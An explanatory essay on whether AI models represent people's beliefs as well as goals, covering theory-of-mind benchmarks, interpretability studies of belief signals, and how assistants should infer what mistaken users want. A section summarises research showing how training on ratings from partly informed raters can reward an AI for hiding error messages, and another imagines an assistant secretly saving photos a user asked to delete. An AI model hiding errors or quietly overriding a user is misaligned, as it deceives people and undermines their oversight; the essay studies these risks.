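The gap between goal and belief scores shows that a model can be good at identifying goals and bad at answering questions about beliefs. A low belief score doesn't show that the model has no representation of beliefs, because it may have missed the relevant events or failed to choose between closely matched answers. A high belief score would be just as ambiguous, because the model might still fail whenever someone's belief is false.

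### Tests that give a different order

Goals are sometimes harder for a model than beliefs. MMToM-QA, a benchmark that Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses videos of a person looking for things in a simulated home and scores goals and beliefs separately. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the videos, it scored 47.0% on beliefs and 29.3% on goals. The same model had scored 86.9% on goals in EgoToM.

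Each question has two options, so the model's 47.0% on beliefs is about what guessing would produce, and its 29.3% on goals is far worse. These figures therefore don't show that the model is better at beliefs. A goal score this low suggests that something leads the model to choose wrong answers more often than it would by guessing. This may be because some of the goal questions involve a person who is wrong about what a cupboard or fridge contains. As with the swapped tea and coffee, an observer who ignored the mistake would tend to pick the wrong goal. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues do not report separate scores for these questions. The comparison does show that whether goals are easier than beliefs depends heavily on the test.

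SimpleToM, a set of short stories that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, tests separately whether models can identify a character's mental state and whether they can use it to predict what the character will do. In one story, a shopper picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps and walks to the till. Models usually answered correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but they often failed to apply this when asked what she would do next, predicting that she would complain instead of paying.

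We might expect the reverse from a pure goal reader, which should predict ordinary behaviour well but fail when asked directly about someone's mind. The form of the question also matters, because a researcher who asked only what the shopper knew would have thought the models understood her, while one who asked only what she would do might have concluded that they did not recognise her ignorance.

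### Matching everything except what the agent saw

A better test would compare items that are identical except for what the agent saw. Suppose someone moves a woman's keys from a drawer to a shelf, and the model has to predict where she will look for them. We could make four versions:

| Where she is during the move | Does she see it? | Where she will look |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, watching | Yes | Shelf |
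| In the room, asleep | No | Drawer |
| Outside, watching through a glass door | Yes | Shelf |
| Outside, behind a wooden door | No | Drawer |

Her goal, the keys and their real location never change, so a difficult scene or an unfamiliar object should affect all four versions alike. A model gets two right if it always names the real location, always names the old location, or has learned from false-belief stories that people who leave the room make mistakes. If we give credit only for getting all four right, these models score zero, and a model that guesses between the drawer and the shelf would succeed on one set in 16 on average.

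As in the infant experiments, adding a third hiding place, such as an empty basket, would help to identify a model that merely predicts that ignorant people will get things wrong.

The test should also include factual questions, such as where the keys are now and whether the door is made of glass. EgoToM has no questions like these, so it is hard to tell whether a model misjudged the wearer's belief or missed what happened. If a model gets the facts right but still predicts that the woman will go to the shelf after she slept through the keys being moved, its mistake can't be explained by a failure to see what happened.

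Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, built stories in a similar way. In one, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" and the listener knows that the window's handle is broken. In one version, the listener also knows that the speaker hasn't heard about the handle, so the question is a request and the sensible response is to explain the problem. In another, both know about the handle and each knows that the other knows, so the speaker is probably asking whether the window will open anyway. The model has to choose the listener's action in each version, and only the speaker's knowledge differs between them.

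Across 200 such simulations, the model often failed to choose actions that fitted the characters' beliefs. This is weak evidence about AI models in general, because Lombardi and Lenci tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in November 2024. Some of the expected answers are also debatable, since mentioning the broken handle would be natural in both versions. Both versions also include what each character knows, so they test only whether the model can use a belief, while the keys test also requires it to work one out.

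The test should also cover other effects of the same belief, such as where the woman would send her son for the keys, to catch a model that relies on one narrow rule about searching. The questions should be about what she will do, say or feel, not what she thinks, because the word "thinks" may prompt a model to consider beliefs it would otherwise ignore. Passing all these tests would show that a model's predictions depend on what the agent saw, but only tests of mistaken identity could show whether it tracks more than registrations.

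The same design works for goals. In the tea and coffee example, which drink the woman probably wants depends on whether she saw the swap. Researchers could show a model two videos in which she walks to the left cupboard, differing only in whether she was looking during the swap. If the model gives the same goal both times, its answers don't account for what she believes, even if it does well on ordinary goal questions.

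## Looking inside AI models for representations of belief

An AI model might correctly predict where the woman will look for her keys in all four versions of the story, and even where she will send her son. A sceptic could still say, as with infants, that it has learned rules linking what people see to what they do. But researchers can record everything that happens inside an AI model while it produces an answer, and they can change what happens.

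### Four criteria

Saying that a model "represents her belief" can be a weak claim or a strong one. Here are four criteria, each stricter than the last:

1. Her belief can be read from the model's internal activity. Someone who sees only that activity can tell where she thinks her keys are.
2. The signal follows her belief and not reality. If she missed the move to the shelf, it still indicates the drawer.
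3. Changing the signal changes the action that the model predicts. If researchers switch it from the drawer to a basket where the keys have never been, the model predicts that she will go to the basket.
4. The signal combines correctly with new goals. After the same switch, the model predicts that she will steer her son away from the basket if she wants to keep the keys from him, and that she will still go to the kettle if she wants tea.

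A pure goal reader would fail the second criterion. The fourth is needed because a signal that only meant "she is about to go to the drawer" could pass the first three. That signal would predict her action but wouldn't help in working out what she would tell her son.

### Probes, interventions and ablation

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one word to another.

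A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from this activity. To build one, researchers run the model on many stories, each followed by a statement such as "The keys are in the drawer". They record the numbers from one attention head and train the probe to tell whether the woman would agree with the statement. Most probes just multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

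P(she would agree) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−total))

The researchers then test the probe on new stories. A high score proves little by itself. If most of the characters have true beliefs, the probe can score well by detecting where the keys really are. The model may also never use the information that the probe finds. And the model has processed the words "she was asleep", so a sufficiently powerful probe could infer her belief from them even if the model had not.

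The last problem affects *CoSToM* by Li, Shi and Deng (2026). They had a language model read negotiations over food, water and firewood. They then copied its activity from one layer into a second copy of the model and asked that copy what each negotiator wanted, believed and intended. The answers were usually most accurate when the activity came from the first few layers, and the paper concludes that models encode mental states there. But activity that early is still close to the words themselves, so the second copy may have worked out the answers by interpreting the words.

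In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether its output changes as predicted. One kind, steering, adds the same set of numbers to the activity in every story. This is crude because it may just make the model more likely to answer that people are mistaken. Researchers therefore also need to check its answers about people who are right. The other kind, patching, replaces some of the activity with activity recorded while the model read a different story.

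Ablation means removing a component of a network and measuring how much worse the network performs. If performance doesn't drop, the component may be useless, other parts of the network may have compensated for its removal, or the test may rarely have required it.

### A network with a belief channel built in

Doering and colleagues designed a network with separate channels for belief and desire, so they did not have to search for a belief signal. They simulated people walking around a map with 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat, study or exercise. All the places were open, but a walker could wrongly believe that up to five were closed. Each walker chose a kind of place according to its preferences, picked one that it believed was open, and took a fairly direct route there.

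The network received ten of a walker's earlier walks, five recent ones and the first part of the current one. The desire channel used the earlier walks to estimate how much the walker liked each place. The belief channel compared the earlier walks with the recent ones to estimate which places the walker thought were closed. For example, if someone who always ate at the same café has stopped going, they may think it has shut. The last part of the network predicted the destination using only the outputs of these two channels and the first part of the current walk. Halfway through a walk, it chose the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

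The researchers then trained one version without the belief channel and another without the desire channel. Removing the desire channel clearly made goal predictions less accurate, especially early in a walk. Without the belief channel, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full network's. This is unsurprising, since walkers were right about 86% of the places and their mistakes often made no difference to where they went.

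The belief channel was also bad at detecting mistakes. Doering and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of places the network marks as "believed closed" that the walker does think are closed. Recall is the share of places the walker thinks are closed that the network marks as such.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

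Suppose a walker thinks that four places are closed, and the network marks eight as closed, including two of those four. Precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 33%, which is what the belief channel scored at the end of training. Its overall accuracy was 76%, lower than the 86% that a network would have scored by calling every place open, although that network's F1 would have been zero. Calling every place closed would have given an F1 of 24%, so 33% is a modest result.

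The belief channel scored about 39% on test walks, and 52% after the researchers made false beliefs more common. Most of the improvement probably came from the test getting easier, since calling every place closed would have scored 46% after this change. The researchers instead take the rise as evidence that the channel had too few examples before.

### Did the belief channel help with unfamiliar mistakes?

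Doering and colleagues also tested the network on two combinations of false beliefs that had not occurred in training. They compared it with a matched network that had the same training on beliefs and desires but could predict destinations from its record of past walks without going through the two channels. The table shows how often each network predicted the right destination.

| Share of walk seen | Familiar walkers, with channels | Familiar walkers, matched network | New walkers, with channels | New walkers, matched network |
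|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.4% | 16.3% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 34.4% | 28.5% | 38.0% | 28.8% |
| 75% | 47.9% | 40.3% | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| 100% | 51.9% | 43.6% | 55.9% | 44.9% |

The network with channels did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the study doesn't establish that representing beliefs helps when people are wrong in unfamiliar ways. The researchers tested the version without a belief channel only on familiar combinations of beliefs, so the advantage here may have come from the desire channel. The advantage was also about as large when the beliefs were familiar. Halfway through a walk, the network with channels led by 5 points for familiar walkers and 9 for new ones, compared with 6 and 9 points when the beliefs were unfamiliar.

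The advantage may not be reliable either. In a further check on familiar beliefs, with five training runs per network, the matched network was right 25% of the time and the network with channels 20%. When false beliefs were more common, the two did about equally well.

### Editing what a walker believes

The channels are useful because researchers can edit them. Halfway through a walk, Doering and colleagues changed the belief channel so that the walker's actual destination counted as closed and similar places as open. The predicted probability of that destination fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. Only the drop for new walkers remained clear when the researchers averaged the results for each walker to avoid treating many walks by the same walker as independent evidence.

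These effects are in the right direction but far too small. In the simulation, a walker never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. Desires had much more influence. Giving a walker the desires typical of people heading for another kind of place raised the probability of that kind by about 15 points.

In a stricter test, the researchers made the same edit to the simulated walker and let it choose a destination again. The network's top prediction matched the walker's new choice 6% to 9% of the time after belief edits and 9% to 22% of the time after desire edits.

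Every place was always open, so the belief signal could not have been tracking reality. It may, however, have tracked changes in a walker's habits rather than a belief that explained those changes. The network learned both channels from labelled examples, so the study shows that a network can make some use of a belief channel when it has one, but not that it would develop one on its own.

### Whose belief does a language model track?

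Nobody tells a language model what the characters in its training text believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for belief signals in Mistral-7B, a small model of the time. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Each version ends with a statement about which milk is in the jug.

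Probes on many attention heads could detect whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at predicting whether *Noor* would think it was true, but on a group of heads in the middle layers, they were right more than 80% of the time.

That result is better than it sounds. Noor agrees with a true statement only if she saw the swap, and with a false one only if she missed it. A probe that just adds up weighted numbers cannot combine two facts in this way. If a head represented the truth of the statement and whether Noor saw the swap separately, the probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. The model therefore seems to have combined the two facts already. The result still calls for some caution, because the researchers probed about a thousand heads and a few will score well by luck.

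They then steered the most informative heads in the direction that meant "true according to the character, but not in reality". The table shows how this affected answers to questions about what characters believed, in Mistral and another small model, DeepSeek-7B. "Both" is the share of stories where the model answered correctly in both versions.

| | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after |
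|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character is right | 95% | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| Character is mistaken | 33% | 66% | 47% | 74% |
| Both | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |

Mistral really improved, and steering in a random direction had almost no effect. DeepSeek got better at stories with mistaken characters but worse at the others, so it mainly became more likely to label characters as mistaken.

The result most relevant to the third criterion comes from Zhu and colleagues, who took the direction they had found with belief questions and applied it to questions about what a character would do next. Mistral's accuracy for mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%, and the share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 26% to 33%. The effect is modest, but it suggests the model uses a common signal for beliefs and the actions that follow from them.

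Later work extended these findings to more models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of other people's beliefs improve as models get larger, but irrelevant changes in wording still disrupt them, and they are less stable than representations of the real situation.

### How a model looks up what a character knows

Probes show where a model holds information but not how the information gets there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced those steps in three larger models, including Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the models what one character believed was in one of the containers. If that character couldn't have known, the right answer was "unknown".

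The researchers found that as the model reads, it labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the labels for Carla and her cup with the word "coffee". When someone asks what Carla thinks is in the cup, the model uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the drink with matching labels, and then retrieves the word for that drink.

The evidence for this is unusually good. The researchers ran the model on a story whose answer was "coffee" and patched in activity from a story with different drinks in a different order, whose answer was "tea". When they patched a late layer, the model answered "tea", because they had copied the word itself. When they patched somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. They had copied only the ticket for the first drink, and the model used it to retrieve the first drink in the original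 story, which was beer.

Other stories stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. Patching the model's activity for that sentence could change its answer from "unknown" to what the character would have seen. In some of the middle layers, this worked only if the researchers also patched the activity for the question. They propose that by those layers the model had made two copies of a label for who could see whom, and that the copies had to match.

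However, nobody in these stories holds a false belief. Bob either knows what is in Carla's cup or doesn't, so the main experiments are about knowledge and ignorance. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in Zhu and colleagues' stories, which do include false beliefs. They asked what a character believed, not what the character would do, and analysed only 80 examples at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly.

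### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

A model might use the same process for questions that have nothing to do with minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found one group of attention heads that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another, in later layers, that retrieves the answer. They found the same pattern when a model answered questions about a photograph taken before a scene changed, and about computer code in which one variable either copies another's value or remains tied to it. If the original variable changes, a copy still has the old value, just as the woman who missed the move still has her old belief.

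This supports the second criterion, because the model keeps an outdated version of the facts apart from the real one. It also suggests that the model can do much of this without treating beliefs as special. The model may still represent beliefs, since people may also use general abilities to understand them. Three-year-olds, for example, have trouble with outdated photographs as well as false beliefs.

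The important difference between a belief and a photograph is that a belief guides its owner's actions. Someone who wants the keys and has an outdated belief that they are in the drawer will look there, whereas an outdated photograph of them in the drawer has no such effect. To find out whether a model treats a belief as a belief, researchers have to examine how it connects the outdated information to what the person wants. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also have processes specific to beliefs.

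### Attention heads in video models

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar signals in models that process video. Its test, GridToM, uses cartoons of two characters moving between three rooms. A character can see what happens next only if they leave the door open. In LLaVA-Next-Video, a small open model, many attention heads from the middle layers onwards distinguished what a character believed from what an all-seeing viewer would know.

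Steering these heads helped less than the paper suggests. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get both versions of a story right 25% of the time. LLaVA-Next-Video originally got both right only 0.8% of the time, because it nearly always gave the same answer whether or not the character had seen what happened. After steering, its answers differed between versions more often, but it got both right only 22% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

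The researchers also steered another model, Qwen2-VL, but their results for it are inconsistent. They report that it was right in 60.4% of stories with true beliefs and 97.4% of those with false beliefs. It must then have got at least 57.8% of the pairs right, but they report only 31.2%.

The probing results are better evidence than the steering results, and they concern genuine mistakes. But GridToM includes only questions about what characters believe, not what they will do, so it doesn't show whether the signal affects predicted actions.

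### Goals and beliefs in the same model

The studies so far looked only at beliefs. Liu and colleagues, who reported the newer scores on EgoToM, also compared a model's internal activity when it answers that test's questions about goals, beliefs and actions. They trained probes to distinguish the model's activity for right answers from its activity for wrong ones. The most informative heads were in the middle layers for all three kinds of question, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones best on questions about goals. The patterns of activity were similar within each kind of question but differed between kinds.

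They then steered the models in two ways. The first was meant to make a model attend more to the video. They found the direction for this by comparing the model's activity for normal clips with its activity for clips they had altered to mislead it. The second pushed the model's activity towards the pattern for right answers. The table gives LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy.

| Steering | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
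|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% |
| Towards the video | 73.2% | 39.2% | 25.3% |
| Towards right answers | 72.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| Both | 74.5% | 45.3% | 29.7% |

Increasing the model's attention to the video improved its performance a lot on goals but hardly at all on beliefs. This is some evidence that models do badly on beliefs for reasons other than poor vision, but it isn't conclusive because the model still received only 24 frames of each clip.

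The study doesn't show that the model represents goals and beliefs separately. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't measure what the camera wearer believes, and it might pick up something about how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers. Most of the beliefs in EgoToM may also be true. Because the researchers found a separate direction for each kind of question, the improvement on actions doesn't show that changing a belief signal changes the predicted action.

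*CoSToM* also compared goals and beliefs, and found that neither was consistently easier to identify. In the negotiations, the second copy of Llama-3-8B identified desires up to 41% of the time, beliefs up to 28% and intentions up to 16%. In conversations where one person tried to persuade another, it used activity from the first layer to identify the second person's intentions 88% of the time, their desires 72% and their beliefs 58%.

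The table compares the studies by the four criteria.

| Study | Belief is readable | Follows belief, not reality | Changes predicted action | Combines with new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doering and colleagues | Poorly, after training on known beliefs | Yes, or follows recent habits | Slightly | Slight effect for walkers with new preferences |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in some heads | Yes, modestly | Not tested |
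| Prakash and colleagues | Yes | Mainly tested with ignorance | Changes answers about beliefs | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, GridToM | Yes | Yes, in some heads | Changes answers about beliefs | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Only right and wrong answers | Not tested | Not tested with a belief signal | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, *CoSToM* | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested with a belief signal | Not tested |

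This work requires access to a model's internal activity, so these studies used open models. Most were small, and all were much less capable than the best models of late 2026. If belief representations improve with size, the best models may do better on all four criteria.

### Testing whether beliefs combine with goals

None of the studies of language or video models kept a character's belief the same while changing the goal, which the fourth criterion requires. Researchers could do this by combining existing methods. They could find the signal for where the woman thinks her keys are using only stories in which she wants to drive to work. They could then switch that signal from the drawer to the basket in stories where she wants to hide the keys from her son. If the signal represents her belief, the model should predict that she will keep him away from the basket. If it only represents where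 she is about to go, the switch should not produce this prediction.

The researchers should also change the belief and the goal together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that changing one part of a network at a time can miss interactions between two parts. In 171 of its 185 test runs on three language models, the expected interaction was more than ten times as visible when both parts were changed at once.

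For the story about the keys, this means running it four times: unchanged, with only the belief switched, with only the goal switched, and with both switched. Suppose the woman first wants her son to fetch the keys, and the new goal is to keep him from finding them. Switching only the belief should make her send him to the basket instead of the drawer. Switching only the goal should make her keep him away from the drawer. With both switched, she should keep him away from the basket but let him open the drawer.

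## Inferring what a mistaken user wants

AI assistants act on what they infer people want, so a wrong inference can do damage. Suppose a user is short of disk space and tells an assistant to delete a folder of research data. She thinks her backup drive has a newer copy, but the last backup failed and the folder is the only copy.

### One request, two interpretations

An assistant that considers only goals and the real situation treats the request as an efficient way to get what deletion would actually achieve, more space and no data. If she wanted to keep the data, deleting the only copy would be a very poor way to do so. It therefore concludes that she no longer wants the files and deletes them.

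An assistant that represents her belief infers instead that she wants to free space and keep the data. Deleting the folder would do both if there were a newer backup, as she believes. The assistant sees that deletion won't do both, so it tells her that the backup failed.

Now suppose she has read the error message about the backup and asks for the deletion anyway. The disk and the request are the same as before, but she has decided the data isn't worth keeping, so the assistant should delete it. The assistant needs evidence of what she has seen or heard to tell the two cases apart.

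| Is there a newer backup? | What she thinks | Her request | Inference from goal and reality | Inference from goal and belief | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | There is | Delete the folder | She doesn't want the data | She wants space and the data | Tell her there is no backup |
| No | There isn't | Delete the folder | She doesn't want the data | She doesn't want the data | Delete it |
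| Yes | There is | Delete the folder | She wants space | She wants space | Delete it |
| Yes | There isn't | Buy more storage | She wants more storage than she has | She wants space and the data | Tell her there is a backup |

An assistant could handle the first case without considering beliefs by following a rule to warn people before destroying the only copy of anything. It's a good rule, but it would lead to a needless warning in the second case and wouldn't help in the fourth, where she is about to pay for storage she may not need. To handle all four cases, the assistant would need only a record of what she last learned about her backups.

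### Learning preferences from people who are mistaken

Some systems also learn people's lasting preferences from their behavior. Random slips average out over many observations, but a persistent false belief pushes every observation in the same direction, so more data makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose a user deletes some old photos every month, each time wrongly thinking that she has copies elsewhere. An assistant starts 90% sure that she values her photos. It assumes she knows there are no copies, and that people who know this delete photos they value 10% of the time and photos they don't value 90% of the time. After one deletion, the assistant is only 50% sure that she values them. After two it is 10% sure, and after three about 1%. If it had known that she thought she had copies, it would have expected the deletions whether or not she valued the photos, and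 stayed at 90%.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences and beliefs together, so it doesn't have to assume the beliefs are correct. In one of their examples, a man takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. He may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when he found the shop shut, but a system that assumes he knew what was open would infer that he wanted the café all along and took an odd way to get there. The detour is evidence that he likes noodles only if he thought the shop was open.

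The model also allows for weak self-control. The short route to the café passes a doughnut shop, so the man may have gone the long way round to avoid temptation. Forty people wrote their own explanations of his route. The three most common kinds were also the three the model rated highest, and one of them was that he had a false belief about the noodle shop.

In another experiment, the man chose doughnuts on two walks and the café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. Evans and colleagues treat this as support for their model, but the margin of error was seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The result does show that many people don't assume someone values most what he chooses most often.

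Another example in the paper is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict this person's behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. Accurate predictions of a user's choices are therefore poor evidence that an assistant has correctly inferred what the user wants.

Uncertainty about the facts can make a person's preferences easier to learn. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studied people who must choose between two options without being sure of the facts, and found that harder decisions can reveal more about how they weigh one kind of mistake against another. For example, suppose our user deletes folders when she is 95% sure there is a backup, but not when she is 80% sure. Her choices imply that she considers losing the data between 4 and 19 times as bad as keeping a folder she could safely have deleted.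 The assistant can work this out only if it knows how sure she was. If it assumes she knew the facts, it will misjudge her preferences.

### Raters who see only part of what an AI did

Companies train assistants partly on human ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the simplest version, a person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one, and training makes the assistant more likely to behave in the preferred way. The standard method assumes that raters know everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what can go wrong when raters don't.

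In the first example, an AI is installing software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The AI can use a setting that hides error messages. If an installation fails with this setting on, the log shows nothing, so the rater can't tell whether the AI hid an error or never attempted the installation, although not attempting it would have been better than breaking something.

Suppose, for illustration, that the user would value an untouched system at 0, a failed installation with an error message at −5, and a failed installation with the error hidden at −6. A suspicious rater sees a log with no error message and thinks there is an 80% chance that it hides a failure. The rater's estimate is 0.8 × −6 = −4.8, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. Training will therefore favour hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log hides a failure.

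The training process makes the same mistake as the assistant that deletes the research data. The rater was choosing between the things they *thought* had happened, but the process treats this as a choice between the things that really happened. The effect is worse here because the AI is rewarded for keeping people mistaken. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

Lang and colleagues' second example has the opposite problem. An installation normally produces no message when it succeeds, and the user prefers a short log. But if the rater tends to assume that silence means the AI skipped the job, training will favour long, detailed logs. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

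They prove that at least one of these faults will appear whenever the behaviour that looks best to raters differs from the behaviour that is best for them. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that raters mostly choose whichever attempt they think is better. Real raters are less consistent, but there is no reason to expect their inconsistency to remove the problem.

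Lang and colleagues then gave the learning process a correct account of what a simulated rater would believe after seeing each log. In four cases where the standard method had failed, the AI now learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the AI still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages are switched off, so the ratings could not show how much the rater would value each of those outcomes. Correctly modelling someone's beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee that their choices will reveal what they want.

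These were tiny simulations in which the researchers knew what the rater believed. Somebody training a real assistant would have to estimate raters' beliefs, which vary from person to person. But when ratings contain enough information to determine what people prefer, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the AI about what matters to them. This would help with the hidden errors, provided that raters could draw out the information the AI actually has.

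### How assistants handle a user's false beliefs

A false belief is easiest to recognise when the user states it outright. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested whether language models could recognise such beliefs. A user might say "I believe that" followed by something false, and then ask whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, because the question is only about what the user believes. Models answered correctly 54.4% of the time on average, compared with about 80.7% when the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary.

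The models often corrected the fact when they should have acknowledged the belief. The study suggests that the models may treat users differently from other people because of their training data or because of a reluctance to attribute false beliefs to the user. If reluctance is the cause, a model might register the user's mistake and still not report it.

With the research data, a tendency to correct facts would be useful, because the user needs to hear that there is no backup. But when a user's belief conflicts with the assistant's information, the conflict doesn't show which of them is wrong. In one test, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, disputed a user's correct statement that Esther Duflo is the youngest person to have won the Nobel prize in economics. An assistant could similarly tell a user that she has no backup when it just can't see the drive in her desk.

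Assistants may also assume too readily that people choose well. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, overestimated how often people choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. When the models instead inferred what someone wanted from a choice, their answers were very similar to people's, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. This is only indirect evidence about the deleted folder, because the user there reasons correctly from a false premise, while the gamblers knew the odds and still departed from the best choice.

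All these models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current assistants would do. The tests also require models to work out what someone believes or will choose, not what an assistant should do about it. An assistant could correctly answer that the user doesn't know about the failed backup and still delete the folder, much as the models in SimpleToM failed to apply their correct answers about the shopper.

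A more direct test would give an assistant a simulated disk and all four versions of the backup story, and record what it does. The versions in which the user is right matter as much as the others, because an assistant that questioned every instruction would get a perfect score if researchers tested only the failed backup that she doesn't know about. Researchers should also vary how the assistant could learn what she thinks. She might say that the data is on the drive, have mentioned it in a message last week, or have been away when the error message appeared.

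### Combining instructions with actions

Users' actions can help to explain their instructions. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described a system called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from both. It assumes that the person has in mind a plan for the two of them and gives an instruction that conveys part of it. The system works out what plan would suit each possible goal, then uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to give this instruction. In simplified form:

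P(goal | actions, instruction) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(instruction | goal, actions) × P(goal)

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given how likely each goal is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on puzzles in which an assistant helps a player reach a gem behind locked doors. If the player asks for a red key and there are two, the direction she walks may show which one she needs.

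In the folder example, the assistant might notice that the user sorted her files by size just before asking for the deletion. This would make it more confident that she wants space, which it could not have learned from the instruction alone. But CLIPS assumes that the person and the assistant can both see the whole environment, so it has no variable for a false belief and would conclude that she wants the space more than the data. To correct this, the system would have to consider possible beliefs along with possible goals. Ying and colleagues built an inference program that can do this, based on Zhi-Xuan's earlier work.

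### Instructions as evidence of intent

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, but models should also understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't address. For example, a request to delete a folder doesn't address what to do if the backup has failed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on using past conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone intends. In the folder example, a message the user sent last week about the backup would be such evidence.

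The Spec also warns against inferring too much. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful when something happens that the user didn't anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to information or consequences they have overlooked, and raise these with them when appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

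In the backup example, the assistant may be almost certain that the user would cancel the deletion if she knew the backup had failed. It should tell her about the failure and let her decide.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The failed backup is arguably an obvious case too. Mowshowitz also reports a change that creates a harder one: users can now override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Suppose the user thinks everything on her computer is backed up, so she tells the assistant to stop warning her about deletions. Her instruction depends on the mistake that a warning would correct. An assistant that represents her belief has a reason to mention the failed backup once, but it should be slow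 to use this reasoning, because otherwise she couldn't rely on it to leave things off when she turns them off.

The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### The case for reading goals alone

An assistant that ignores users' beliefs has less to work out, and it will usually be right, because people tend to know the relevant facts about their own files. The models in EgoToM were also much better at identifying goals than beliefs, so an assistant that relied on its guesses about beliefs might be using its weaker skill.

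A wrong guess about beliefs can also do harm. Suppose a user wants to get rid of photos of a former partner and knows that there are no other copies. An assistant that wrongly thinks she is mistaken might quietly save a copy first, which would give her the false belief that the photos were gone. The more general danger is that an assistant can nearly always think of some mistake that would explain away a request it disagrees with, because many pairs of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour.

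These are strong reasons not to *act* on a guess about what someone believes, but much weaker reasons not to make the guess, because the assistant can use it just to decide what to say. If the guess is wrong, the user has read one sentence she didn't need. Being right on average is also less reassuring when some mistakes do much more harm than others, and some of a goal-only assistant's errors will be permanent.

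### When asking is better than inferring

We can estimate when a question is worth the interruption. If it would reveal the user's mistake, the assistant should ask whenever:

chance that she is mistaken × cost of the error > cost of asking

Suppose the data would take ten hours to recreate and a question takes ten seconds to answer. Ten hours is 3,600 times as long as ten seconds, so asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 3,600 chance that she is mistaken. The assistant doesn't need to be good at inferring beliefs to know that the chance is higher than that. If she could restore the folder from the recycle bin in a minute, the threshold would rise to 1 in 6, and the assistant should usually delete it without asking.

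But people stop reading warnings if they see too many. An assistant that represents the user's beliefs can warn only when there is some sign that the user has missed something, instead of warning about every deletion.

The question should also give the user the fact she is missing. "Are you sure you want to delete this folder?" is nearly useless, because she thinks she has a backup and is sure. "I can't find a backup newer than March. Delete the folder anyway?" gives her that fact and allows for the possibility that the assistant is the one who is wrong. To choose that fact from everything it could mention, the assistant has to compare what is true with what she probably thinks.

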